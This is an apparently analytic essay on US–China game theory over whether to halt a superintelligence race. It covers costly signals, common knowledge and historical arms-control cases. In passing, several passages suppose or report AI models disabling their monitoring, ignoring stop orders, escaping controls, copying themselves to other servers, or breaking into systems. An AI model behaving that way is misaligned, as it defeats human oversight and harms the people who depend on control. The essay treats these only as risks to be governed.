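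The Americans had given the Soviets some grounds for suspicion. Nixon's order allowed research into offensive uses of germs, and much of that research was secret. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept some biological agents and toxins despite the ban. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped to motivate the Soviet programme. They may have helped to sustain it, but Moscow had created Biopreparat before the Senate hearings, so the revelations cannot explain why the programme initially expanded.

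American intelligence may have persuaded Moscow that the United States had not given up biological weapons. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the FBI had used double agents to feed the Soviet Union false reports of a continuing secret biological programme. David Wise had described a similar operation involving nerve gas in *Cassidy's Run*, published the same year. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas examined Garthoff's claim in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme. It remains plausible, but no published Soviet document shows that the false reports led the Soviet Union to expand its programme.

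Causes other than distrust of Nixon could have been enough to drive the Soviet programme. Alibek and another veteran of the programme, Igor Domaradskij, both describe how Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biologist, promoted the new genetics to the leadership as a source of weapons. This also brought money to a science that Soviet ideology had held back for decades. And a government that wanted biological weapons had a reason to build them whatever it believed about Nixon, either to keep up with the United States if he was lying or to be the only power with such weapons if he was telling the truth. Evidence that Moscow doubted him therefore does not show that it would have stopped if it had trusted him.

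The Soviet programme is a harder test of whether uncontrollability restrains states. According to Alibek, it prepared smallpox and plague for use as weapons. Both pass from person to person, so Nixon's warning applied to them much better than to the American arsenal. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and moved some of the work to Kazakhstan. The programme continued despite the leak, although anthrax does not spread between people and the deaths were confined to one area.

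### How far the case carries over to superintelligence

Having a substitute made a large difference in 1969. In the thin-ice example, with C at 5, the tipping point was a risk of about 17 per cent. If the state can already get 95 per cent of the benefit another way, the new technology adds only 0.05 instead of 1, so the state should stop at a risk of 0.05/(0.05 + 5), or about 1 per cent. If the technology adds nothing, any risk is enough reason to stop. Nixon's advisers thought that lethal germs added almost nothing to nuclear weapons, so either a mild fear or a desire for good publicity could tip the decision.

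People who expect superintelligence to bring dominance think it would add a great deal to a government's power, and that nothing the government already owns could replace it. Companies also expect to profit from it, so they are building it with their own money and would resist a ban. No comparable industry profited from biological weapons in 1969. A secret violation would also matter far more. The United States survived two decades without knowing the size of Biopreparat, but if a rival secretly finished a superintelligence, the United States might not have time to find out.

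Permitted research would be harder to separate from forbidden work in AI than in biology. When Kissinger asked how to tell defensive biological research from offensive, the CIA's representative answered that defensive research would not prepare for mass production. Software has no mass-production stage, and a laboratory that trains a dangerous model to study its flaws can copy it onto other machines within hours. A halt to superintelligence that exempted alignment research could therefore create the same suspicions as Nixon's exception for defence, and those suspicions would be better justified.

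In other respects the case is more encouraging. Uncontrollability mattered to American officials in 1969 because it made biological weapons less useful, even though few of the officials seem to have feared for their own lives. The same could happen with superintelligence. A general who doubts that a system will follow orders has a professional reason not to want it, even without believing that it might kill everyone. Armed forces that saw an uncontrolled superintelligence as a weapon that does not work would be much easier to restrain than ones that saw it as dangerous but worth having.

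The argument about cheap imitation also applies to AI. A country that leads in AI may lose by pioneering a technology that others can copy or steal, just as a nuclear power had little reason to perfect a weapon that poorer states could make. The argument is strongest if the lead would be short. If the first superintelligence could prevent anyone else from building a second, its owner would not have to worry about imitators.

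Weaker AI systems that people can reliably control might also become a substitute for superintelligence. If they provided most of the medicines, economic growth and military protection that governments want, superintelligence would add less, and a smaller fear would be enough for governments to give it up. Their choice would then be closer to the one Nixon faced, although a state that wanted dominance would still have a reason to pursue superintelligence.

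## Whether a rival's professed fear can be believed

A state that is thinking of giving up superintelligence needs to know whether its rival fears losing control, whereas Nixon could give up biological weapons without knowing whether Moscow feared them. If the rival claims to fear losing control, the state has to decide whether to believe it.

### Reasons to feign fear and reasons to hide it

A government that doesn't fear losing control of AI can still gain by claiming to. A warning might persuade a rival to slow down, or win over countries that have no frontier AI and want limits on those that do. It can also make chip export controls or tighter supervision of domestic companies look like a way to protect humanity.

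A government that really is afraid may prefer not to say so. Admitting fear would weaken its position in brinkmanship and could scare off the private investors who fund much of American AI development.

A government's fear of losing control of AI strengthens its threat to sabotage a rival's project, so it may want to seem terrified when it warns the rival not to build advanced AI, and calm when the two negotiate over who will stop first. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, describes both incentives in general terms. States play down their differences with a rival to avoid its opposition, and exaggerate them to win concessions. He concludes that reassurance is the harder of the two to make credible.

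### Cheap talk and costly signals

Political scientists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that a state would take if it held the professed belief, but that would require too great a sacrifice if it were pretending. Robert Jervis drew an early version of this distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Snyder's 2000 profile, *Robert Jervis*, explains that he contrasted signals, which are easy to send, with "indices", behaviour that a state cannot fake because doing so would take too much sacrifice or because the behaviour is too much a part of its make-up. A minister's speech about runaway AI is a signal in Jervis's sense. The electricity that a country's largest data centres use is closer to an index, because nobody can train a huge model without it.

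The Straits Times article on Chen Yixin's essay describes Amodei's slogan "pace the frontier" as "incredibly hollow", and notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both agreed with the slogan. Competitors can easily agree on words that do not oblige any of them to stop.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) describes two main ways to make a signal costly. A state sinks costs when it spends resources now, whatever happens later, as when it mobilises troops. It ties its hands when it ensures that it will suffer later if it breaks its word, usually by making a promise in front of its own public. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though he accepts that this logic does not hold in every real case.

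Beijing's professed fear is more believable if it does something that a government feigning fear would be reluctant to do. Suppose Washington thinks Beijing's fear is equally likely to be sincere or feigned. If Beijing makes a statement that 90 per cent of sincere governments and 80 per cent of insincere ones would make, the chance that it is sincere rises only to 90/(90 + 80), or 53 per cent. If Beijing instead does something that 60 per cent of sincere governments but only 10 per cent of insincere ones would do, the chance rises to 60/(60 + 10), or 86 per cent.

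If Washington began with only a 10 per cent belief in Beijing's sincerity, that belief would rise to 11 per cent after the statement and 40 per cent after the act. Silence would be more informative than the statement. If Washington began at even odds and Beijing said nothing, Washington's belief would fall to 33 per cent, because nearly every frightened government would have spoken.

The more a state fears losing control, the less proof it needs that its rival shares the fear. In the level race that Roussel and colleagues model, a state with C at 2 should pause only if its rival is at least 79 per cent likely to pause too. If sincere rivals pause and pretenders race, the act would persuade this state but the statement alone would not. With C at 5, the threshold falls to 20 per cent, so a state that thought its rival equally likely to pause or race should pause without any signal.

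A statement can also be believable if making it would harm a speaker who didn't mean it. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that a threat can damage a whole relationship, which gives a less determined state a reason not to bluff. Similarly, *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* argues that leaders can sometimes reveal that they mean to cooperate just by saying so, if firms spend heavily to prepare for the cooperation they expect. Suppose a US president called superintelligence too dangerous to build and investors cancelled data centres in response. A president who secretly wanted to race would have damaged the American effort. The market reaction that gives a frightened leader a reason to keep quiet would therefore also make the leader's words believable.

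### When the pretender would pay more

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested his model and strongly supported its predictions about the direction of signals' effects. But in a race to superintelligence, the untrustworthy state may be more willing to take such risks.

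In the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state and a joint race is worth 1. Suppose a state could persuade its rival to stop racing by burning money. A sincere state would gain 9 if its rival stopped, so it would burn up to that much. A state that valued racing alone at 12 could keep racing after its rival stopped and gain 11, so it would burn any amount that the sincere state would.

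Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about American promises not to trample other countries. They argue that an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, so it will accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would and then bide its time. They say the same of installment costs, which a state pays later no matter what it does.

A deposit, by contrast, can make even a pretender keep its word. If a pretender loses a deposit of 3 when it resumes racing, it gets 9 by cheating and 10 by keeping its word. A sincere state never loses the money, and the rival no longer needs to know whether the fear was real. Patell and Guest class such deposits as reducible costs, which a state pays up front and can recover by behaving well. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, found in experiments that only this type of cost could improve credibility even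 when it was low. But the deposit may have to be very large. A state that valued racing alone at 1,000 would need a deposit of more than 990.

### What a frightened government could do

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Its examples include public pledges to test models and accounting for the chips in data centres. The most obvious way for a rival to show that it fears losing control is to halt a frontier training run.

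A halt delays a rival that is only pretending to be afraid. A month's delay matters much less to a state two years ahead than to one whose rival is close behind, so the same halt can be weak or strong evidence of fear. The pretender can also make up some of the loss by using the idle chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments. From outside, a halt out of fear looks much like one caused by a software fault, a power shortage or disappointing results. A company's halt also reveals little about whether its government is afraid. The US government, for example, had not ordered OpenAI's pauses in 2026.

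Spending on safety is easier to fake, because a state that wants dominance also wants a superintelligence that obeys it. CSET counts large investments in test facilities as sunk costs, but a state feigning fear would still benefit from much of that investment. The real sacrifice is slower AI progress, and outsiders seldom see how a laboratory divides its chips between safety and capability. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence, but Fortune reported the next year that the research team had never received it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists such "fakeability" among the main problems with signals from AI developers, along with shifts in a signal's meaning once people have a perverse incentive to send it.

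Inspection is most threatening to a state that is only pretending to be afraid, since inspectors might find the project it is hiding. But agreeing to inspection would not prove that a state's fear is real. Patell and Guest point out that a rival needs to know both what the declared systems can do and that no undeclared ones exist, and a pretender with one good hiding place could open every other site. A state that is behind also has a selfish reason to propose mutual inspection, because it may learn more than it reveals. Refusal would not prove bad faith either. Inspectors could pick up trade secrets and learn which buildings to sabotage, and Yoder finds that reassuring acts often leave even an honest state more exposed.

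A domestic law constrains a government if someone will enforce it. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in a day, but a president needs Congress to repeal a statute. In China the Party stands above the courts, so a law binds it less. Voters may do little to hold leaders to their assurances. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for backing down from threats, or did not punish them at all. Patell and Guest, however, cite another experiment in which public disapproval made assurances credible.

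Governments can also pass laws for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Large companies may welcome rules that small ones cannot afford to follow, and a government may want control over what chatbots say. Yoder considers such ambiguity a general obstacle to reassurance, because the rival cannot tell which concern lies behind an act. It is a serious problem for Chinese AI rules, since the access controls and activity records that might help contain a runaway system also help the Party prevent the unrest it fears.

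Publishing one's own AI failures invites lawsuits, fines and lost customers, so doing it is some evidence of sincere fear. But a government that wanted to scare its rival into stopping would also be glad to publish alarming incidents, so sincere and insincere states may behave alike. A company may also disclose that its model broke into a system because the victim was about to reveal it, or because the model's hacking ability could attract customers. Disclosure is much more useful when it contains enough detail for the rival's engineers to reproduce the failure, because they can then find the danger in their own models without trusting whoever disclosed it.

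Allowing inspectors into any site comes closest to the act that only 10 per cent of pretenders would take. Two such acts would raise the probability that a rival's fear is sincere from 50 to 97 per cent if a pretender that faked the first were no more likely than others to fake the second. A determined pretender probably would be more likely to fake both, which would make the figure lower.

### Suspicion in Beijing and Washington

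Amodei's September essay asked for a global slowdown and for continued limits on China's access to advanced chips. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, report that the day after the essay appeared, Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". To an official in Beijing, both men wanted China to stay behind, even though Amodei professed much more fear than Trump did.

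The charge that such warnings serve American advantage is fair as a description of Amodei's proposal to keep chips from Chinese developers, which would preserve the American lead whether or not he is afraid. But the proposal should hardly change Beijing's estimate of his sincerity, because an American who really thought those developers were careless would make the same demand as one who was only pretending to.

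Some Chinese commentators doubt the motive behind American expressions of fear but accept that the danger is real. Chen Qingrui (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* in the state-run *Global Times*, reports experts' complaints about Washington's anxiety over China and argues that the shared risks would remain even if one side won the race. The newspaper had also been milder towards people with less to gain. It dismissed Amodei's essay in an editorial, but three days earlier it had carried the Anthropic researchers' warnings as ordinary news, in the report that Cowhig translated.

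Coxon had given up his job, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter in July asking the American government for rules to slow AI development. People who want limits on their own employers are hard to describe as agents of containment. But Beijing needs to know what the American government believes, and these people's sincerity is evidence only of what engineers think.

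Americans have similar reasons to doubt Chinese talk of safety. A country that is behind gains if the leader slows down, and a rising state has an incentive to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later. Yoder uses this incentive to explain why American observers struggled to judge China's intentions in the early 2000s. Cooperation helped China avoid containment, so it would have cooperated even if its aims were hostile. Castillo and Chan note that Xi's proposals on AI governance also appeal to developing countries and promote China as a pioneer of open-source AI. The proposals could as easily be a bid for allies as a response to danger.

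Costly acts may not overcome these suspicions. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how Britain judged Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. The evidence fitted her theory that leaders who already distrust a rival tend to explain away even costly reassurance as deceit or self-interest. In the worked example, a hawk who thought that half of all pretenders would do the same thing would raise their estimate that the rival was sincere only from 50 to 55 per cent. *Price of Peace* (2020) found something similar among ordinary Americans in two survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The signals drove opinion further apart because the people most likely to change their minds were those who least needed reassurance.

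Yarhi-Milo also argues that leaders rely heavily on vivid impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies focus on what they can count, such as weapons. If that holds for AI, shutting down a data centre might impress American analysts more than it would a president who had just met Xi at a summit.

### Whether a show of fear invites a rival to press ahead

A government that convinces its rival it is afraid may end up worse off. In a contest of brinkmanship, a rival that knows how frightened the government is can get its way by creating a risk slightly higher than the government will accept. In the earlier example, the more fearful state would accept a risk of only 3 per cent.

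The danger is smaller when each side is only choosing whether to race. In the level race, a rival that puts C at 1 races whatever it expects the other state to do, so hiding fear would not stop it. A rival that puts C at 5 races only if it expects the other state to race, so a government that hides its fear from that rival loses the chance of a joint pause.

A government that shows its fear can protect itself by attaching conditions to a halt in AI development. It could halt for three months, say it will resume if its rival carries on, and offer to extend the halt if the rival joins. A state too frightened ever to resume cannot make the threat to do so believable, but it can still threaten sabotage, and its fear makes that threat more believable.

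## Turning private fear into common knowledge

Even if Washington and Beijing both fear losing control of AI, they may still race. Suppose American spies steal a document proving that China's leaders are afraid. Beijing already knows that Washington is afraid, but it doesn't know about the theft. It may therefore still assume that Washington thinks China is confident. In that case, it will expect Washington to race, and will race too. American analysts who foresee this will recommend racing as well, even though both governments would rather stop. Washington could correct Beijing's mistake by telling it what it knows, but that would expose its spies.

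### How sure a state has to be

A trust dilemma with these payoffs shows how much such doubts matter:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 3 | −4 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 3p − 4(1 − p) and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Pausing is better when:

7p − 4 > p + 1

So p must be above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. In the story of the stolen document, suppose Beijing sees a 30 per cent chance that Washington believes Beijing is unafraid and will race for that reason. Beijing can then be at most 70 per cent sure that Washington will pause, which is below the threshold.

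The figure is high because a state that pauses alone loses so much. If pausing alone had a payoff of 0, a state would pause whenever 3p > p + 1, so it would need to be only 50 per cent sure that its rival would pause too. Governments can reduce that loss without learning anything about each other's thinking. A state that pauses for a month and can see within a week whether its rival has followed risks much less than one that pauses for a year with no way to check. Such checks depend on verification technology that both sides trust.

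### A hundred messages

Even if the two governments tell each other that they are afraid and confirm that they have heard, their fear may not become common knowledge. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that this problem can remain however many confirmations arrive.

His game can be adapted to the AI race. In the adapted game, there is a 51 per cent chance that superintelligence is safe enough that each state would race whatever the other does, and a 49 per cent chance that it is dangerous and the payoffs above apply. These percentages come from the version of the game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. Only Washington learns which is true. If superintelligence is dangerous, Washington's computer automatically sends Beijing a message. Beijing's computer confirms it, Washington's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1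 per cent chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each government sees only how many messages its own computer has sent.

- Beijing hears nothing. Either there is no danger (51 per cent), or there is and the message went astray (0.49 per cent). Beijing is therefore about 99 per cent sure that there is no danger and that Washington is racing, so it races.
- Washington sends a message and gets no reply. Either the message went astray (1 per cent) or the reply did (0.99 per cent). Washington must therefore allow a slightly better than even chance that Beijing heard nothing and is racing. It needs to be 83 per cent sure of a pause, so it races.
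- Beijing replies and hears no more. By the same arithmetic, there is a slightly better than even chance that its reply went astray and that Washington is racing for the reason just given. Beijing races.

The same argument applies to every later message. The exchange lasts about 100 messages on average. Both governments still race, even though by then each knows of the danger, knows that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels.

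### Why governments may need less

Real governments are probably not so helpless, because the result depends on how much a state loses by pausing alone. A government that gets no reply to its last message can be just under 50 per cent sure that the message arrived, far short of the 83 per cent it needs to pause. But if the payoff from pausing alone were 0.5, a state would need to be only 33 per cent sure, and Washington could pause after its first message.

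Endless confirmation is also part of the problem. If Washington could send only one message and Beijing could not reply, Washington would be 99 per cent sure that the message had arrived. Both could then pause, provided both understood the message as the signal to do so.

People also do not reason through a hundred steps. In *A Course in Game Theory* (1994), Martin Osborne and Rubinstein found it hard to imagine that a player who saw the number 17 on the screen would refuse to cooperate when the risks were small. If governments think only a few steps ahead, they can coordinate after a few messages get through.

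A public event can do more to help two sides coordinate than any number of private messages. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (1989) that players can often coordinate with a strong shared belief instead of certainty. Suppose American and Chinese officials watch an AI system escape its controls in the same room, and each side is 95 per cent sure that the other understood what it saw. If both treat the event as the cue to pause, each is 95 per cent sure that the other will pause, well above the 83 per cent threshold. Because they can see each other watching, neither has to worry about whether a last message arrived.

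*Faulty Communication*, a later analysis of Rubinstein's game, finds that coordination can still fail when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. A series of summits with different guest lists may therefore achieve less than one meeting of everyone who has to act.

### Nuclear winter in two capitals

In the 1980s scientists tried to make the American and Soviet governments share a fear of nuclear winter. Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues calculated in *Nuclear Winter* (1983) that smoke from a large nuclear war could cool the land to between −15 and −25 °C. Vladimir Aleksandrov, a Soviet modeller, obtained similar results using a version of an American climate model. Turco's group presented its work at a conference in Washington that autumn, with a satellite link to Moscow that let scientists on each side see the other side accept the danger.

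The warning reached Ronald Reagan, who told the *New York Times* in February 1985 that a single volcano had once caused snow in July, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do. But the next month his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, sent Congress a report that accepted the possibility of severe cooling and used it to support missile defence and other policies the administration already had.

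The best evidence of an effect in Moscow is Mikhail Gorbachev's account. He told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2000 that the models had been "a great stimulus" to act. But that was a politician's recollection long afterwards, and a struggling economy gave him another strong reason to want fewer weapons. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until about 1986. That year Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* that better models gave much milder cooling, so the shared belief weakened soon after it had formed. It is fair to say that the idea of nuclear winter helped some leaders argue for what they already wanted, but it is much harder to show that it changed a decision.

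### The Geneva statement and the scientists' channel

On 21 November 1985, after their first summit, Reagan and Gorbachev jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had been using the phrase since 1982, so Moscow learned little new about him from it. But because the two leaders issued the statement together, each could see that the other had accepted it, and so could their generals and the public.

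Two years after Reagan and Gorbachev jointly declared in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, they signed a treaty eliminating their countries' intermediate-range land-based missiles. The statement may have helped, but Gorbachev also made large concessions for his own reasons, and historians cannot know what would have happened without it. In January 2022 the five main nuclear powers repeated the statement. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Vladimir Putin soon put its nuclear forces on a higher state of alert. Nobody has fought a nuclear war since 1985, so events have not disproved the statement, but it clearly did not stop a government from using the fear of nuclear war.

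Soviet and Western scientists also met privately at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), credits these meetings with some influence on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. In the mid-1960s American participants argued that such defences would drive an arms race. Soviet officials thought it absurd to object to a purely defensive weapon, and Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin was still telling President Lyndon Johnson so in 1967. It took most of a decade for the Soviet Union to go from hearing the argument to signing the treaty, and cost and technical problems also pushed it to sign. Still, the case suggests that private talks can spread an unfamiliar idea if the scientists who hear it advise their own leaders.

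### What scientists and summits have done for AI

The two governments came closest to acknowledging this fear publicly in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which the United States, China and 26 other countries warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mentioned problems of control. But China sent only a vice-minister, and the American administration that signed has since left office. What two governments know about each other can lapse when one of them changes. At a later summit in the same series, in Paris in February 2025, the United States did not sign the closing declaration, though China did.

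The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, written by about 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by some 30 governments. Because the report is public, Washington can be sure that Beijing has access to the same evidence, but not that anyone senior there has read it. The report also describes how much experts disagree about loss of control, so two governments could read all of it and still reach different estimates of the risk.

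Leading scientists, including Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety and published joint statements. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, they proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Like Pugwash, these meetings bring together people whom officials respect for private discussion. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy argues that such unofficial talks build agreement among experts that can later support official talks. This is plausible, but when scientists publish a statement, each government learns more about the scientists than about the other government.

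The most public warning so far came on 23 September 2026, when Dario Amodei and Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed starting with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check one another's promises, and later a global alert system. Speakers at the Council called for AI to stay under human control, and the next day Xi Jinping used almost the same words at the White House. The U.S. and Chinese governments almost certainly both heard the warning and knew that the other had heard it.

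### Official talks

When US and Chinese officials first met on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises. The two governments also seem to have wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated them largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, and Washington as a way to manage a particular security risk. Americans therefore could not tell from the Chinese officials' attendance whether they came because they feared AI or because they wanted better relations.

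The channel described in Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* did not continue after the American presidency changed hands. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls it remarkable that the two countries then went more than two years without official talks on AI. Alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model helped end the gap, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), and in May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks.

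Events in September show how hard it is to establish common knowledge when leaders contradict themselves. For the moment, each government could be sure the other knew only that neither would admit to being afraid. On the 14th, Trump posted that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, the Chinese foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

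Six days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI with Vice-Premier He Lifeng during economic and trade consultations in New York. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. On the 24th, shortly before seeing Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. According to China's record of the meeting, however, he said that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate on it. Stan (2026) notes in *‘Always under human control’* that the White House had published no account of its own by the next morning. A Chinese official who trusted the record and an American official who trusted the post would have had opposite ideas of what the two presidents had told each other.

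The written result was clearer. Both governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the American text has "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese one has "AI". The announcements created common knowledge, but only of the fact that the two governments mean to talk. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not define an incident, and quotes Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

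That gap could matter a great deal in a crisis. If Beijing considers a model copying itself to another server an incident and Washington does not, American silence would look like concealment to Beijing. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that a week before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing public about who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning. In Shenzhen the two presidents agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great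 interest but had not gone into a definition.

| Channel | What becomes public | Who hears it at first hand |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | The whole text | Ministers and their officials |
| International AI Safety Report | The whole text | Scientists and government advisers |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Closing statements | Scientists, some with access to officials |
| Bessent's talks with He Lifeng | Short summaries | Senior officials who report to the presidents |
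| Trump–Xi meetings | Each side's own account | The two people who decide |
| Incident channel | Its existence | Not yet known |

The channels that give the fullest public account of the danger seldom include the people who would order a pause, while the two presidents meet in private and describe their meetings differently. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that private talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. But Beijing knows that the same insight could help Washington win a race.

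### Watching the same failure

A joint test could help turn this private fear into common knowledge. Chinese experts have suggested technical exchanges on evaluating models, and joint or parallel exercises between the two countries. In the simplest version, engineers from both countries would agree on a test, run it on a model that neither government considers secret, and show the result to senior advisers from both sides at once. If the model disabled its monitoring or ignored an order to stop, each delegation would see the failure and see the other delegation react.

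Nuclear history offers a good precedent. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites, in Nevada and Kazakhstan, to settle an argument over how well they could estimate the size of a test. A treaty limiting such tests, signed in 1974, came into force in 1990. Better political relations helped, but the experiment directly addressed an objection that talks had not resolved.

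An AI test would settle less than an explosion, which has a definite size, because people who see one model misbehave can still argue that the next model, or their own, will be better. The United States and China would also be starting almost from nothing, since China was not in the network of government AI safety institutes that ran joint tests of AI agents in 2025. They might begin with definitions. Before the September talks, the analyst Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

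### Empty words

A joint statement about superintelligence might change nothing. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI, still unexplained when Udinmwen wrote about it, may be an example. The game theorist Robert Aumann described a deeper problem in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). In the trust dilemma above, a state that secretly plans to race gets 2 if its rival pauses and 1 if its rival races, so it wants its rival to pause and will sign the same promise to pause as a state that plans to keep it.

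Katzke and Futerman class public statements as a fairly weak way for a state to commit itself, because a state that breaks its word risks only its credibility and some social penalty. But even a small penalty helps. If racing after a public promise lowers a state's payoff by 1, the state should pause if it is at least 67 per cent confident that its rival will too, down from 83 per cent without the penalty. If the penalty is above 5, it should pause even when it is sure that its rival is racing. Officials in each government can also learn from a public statement what to prepare for, which they cannot do from an unrecorded conversation between two presidents.

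### When alarm advertises the prize

The other objection is that a leader told that superintelligence could destroy the world may conclude that it could also win a war. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be working on them. Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee on uranium, the first step towards an American bomb. Weinberger's use of nuclear winter to support missile defence was a milder example.

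In the trust dilemma, the warning's effect depends on whether a leader is more impressed by the power or the danger. A leader who is impressed by the power and raises the value of racing alone from 2 to 2.5 must be 91 per cent sure that the rival will pause before pausing too. If that value rises above 3, the leader races whatever the rival does. A leader who is impressed by the danger and lowers the value from 2 to 1 needs to be only 71 per cent sure.

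In 2026 alarm about AI seems to have encouraged both cooperation and rivalry. Mythos helped to bring the American and Chinese governments back to talks, but Reuters reports that in the week of the Shenzhen summit Washington also tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. The incidents that frightened people most that year were poor arguments for restraint, because a model that can break into foreign networks has a skill that armed forces want.
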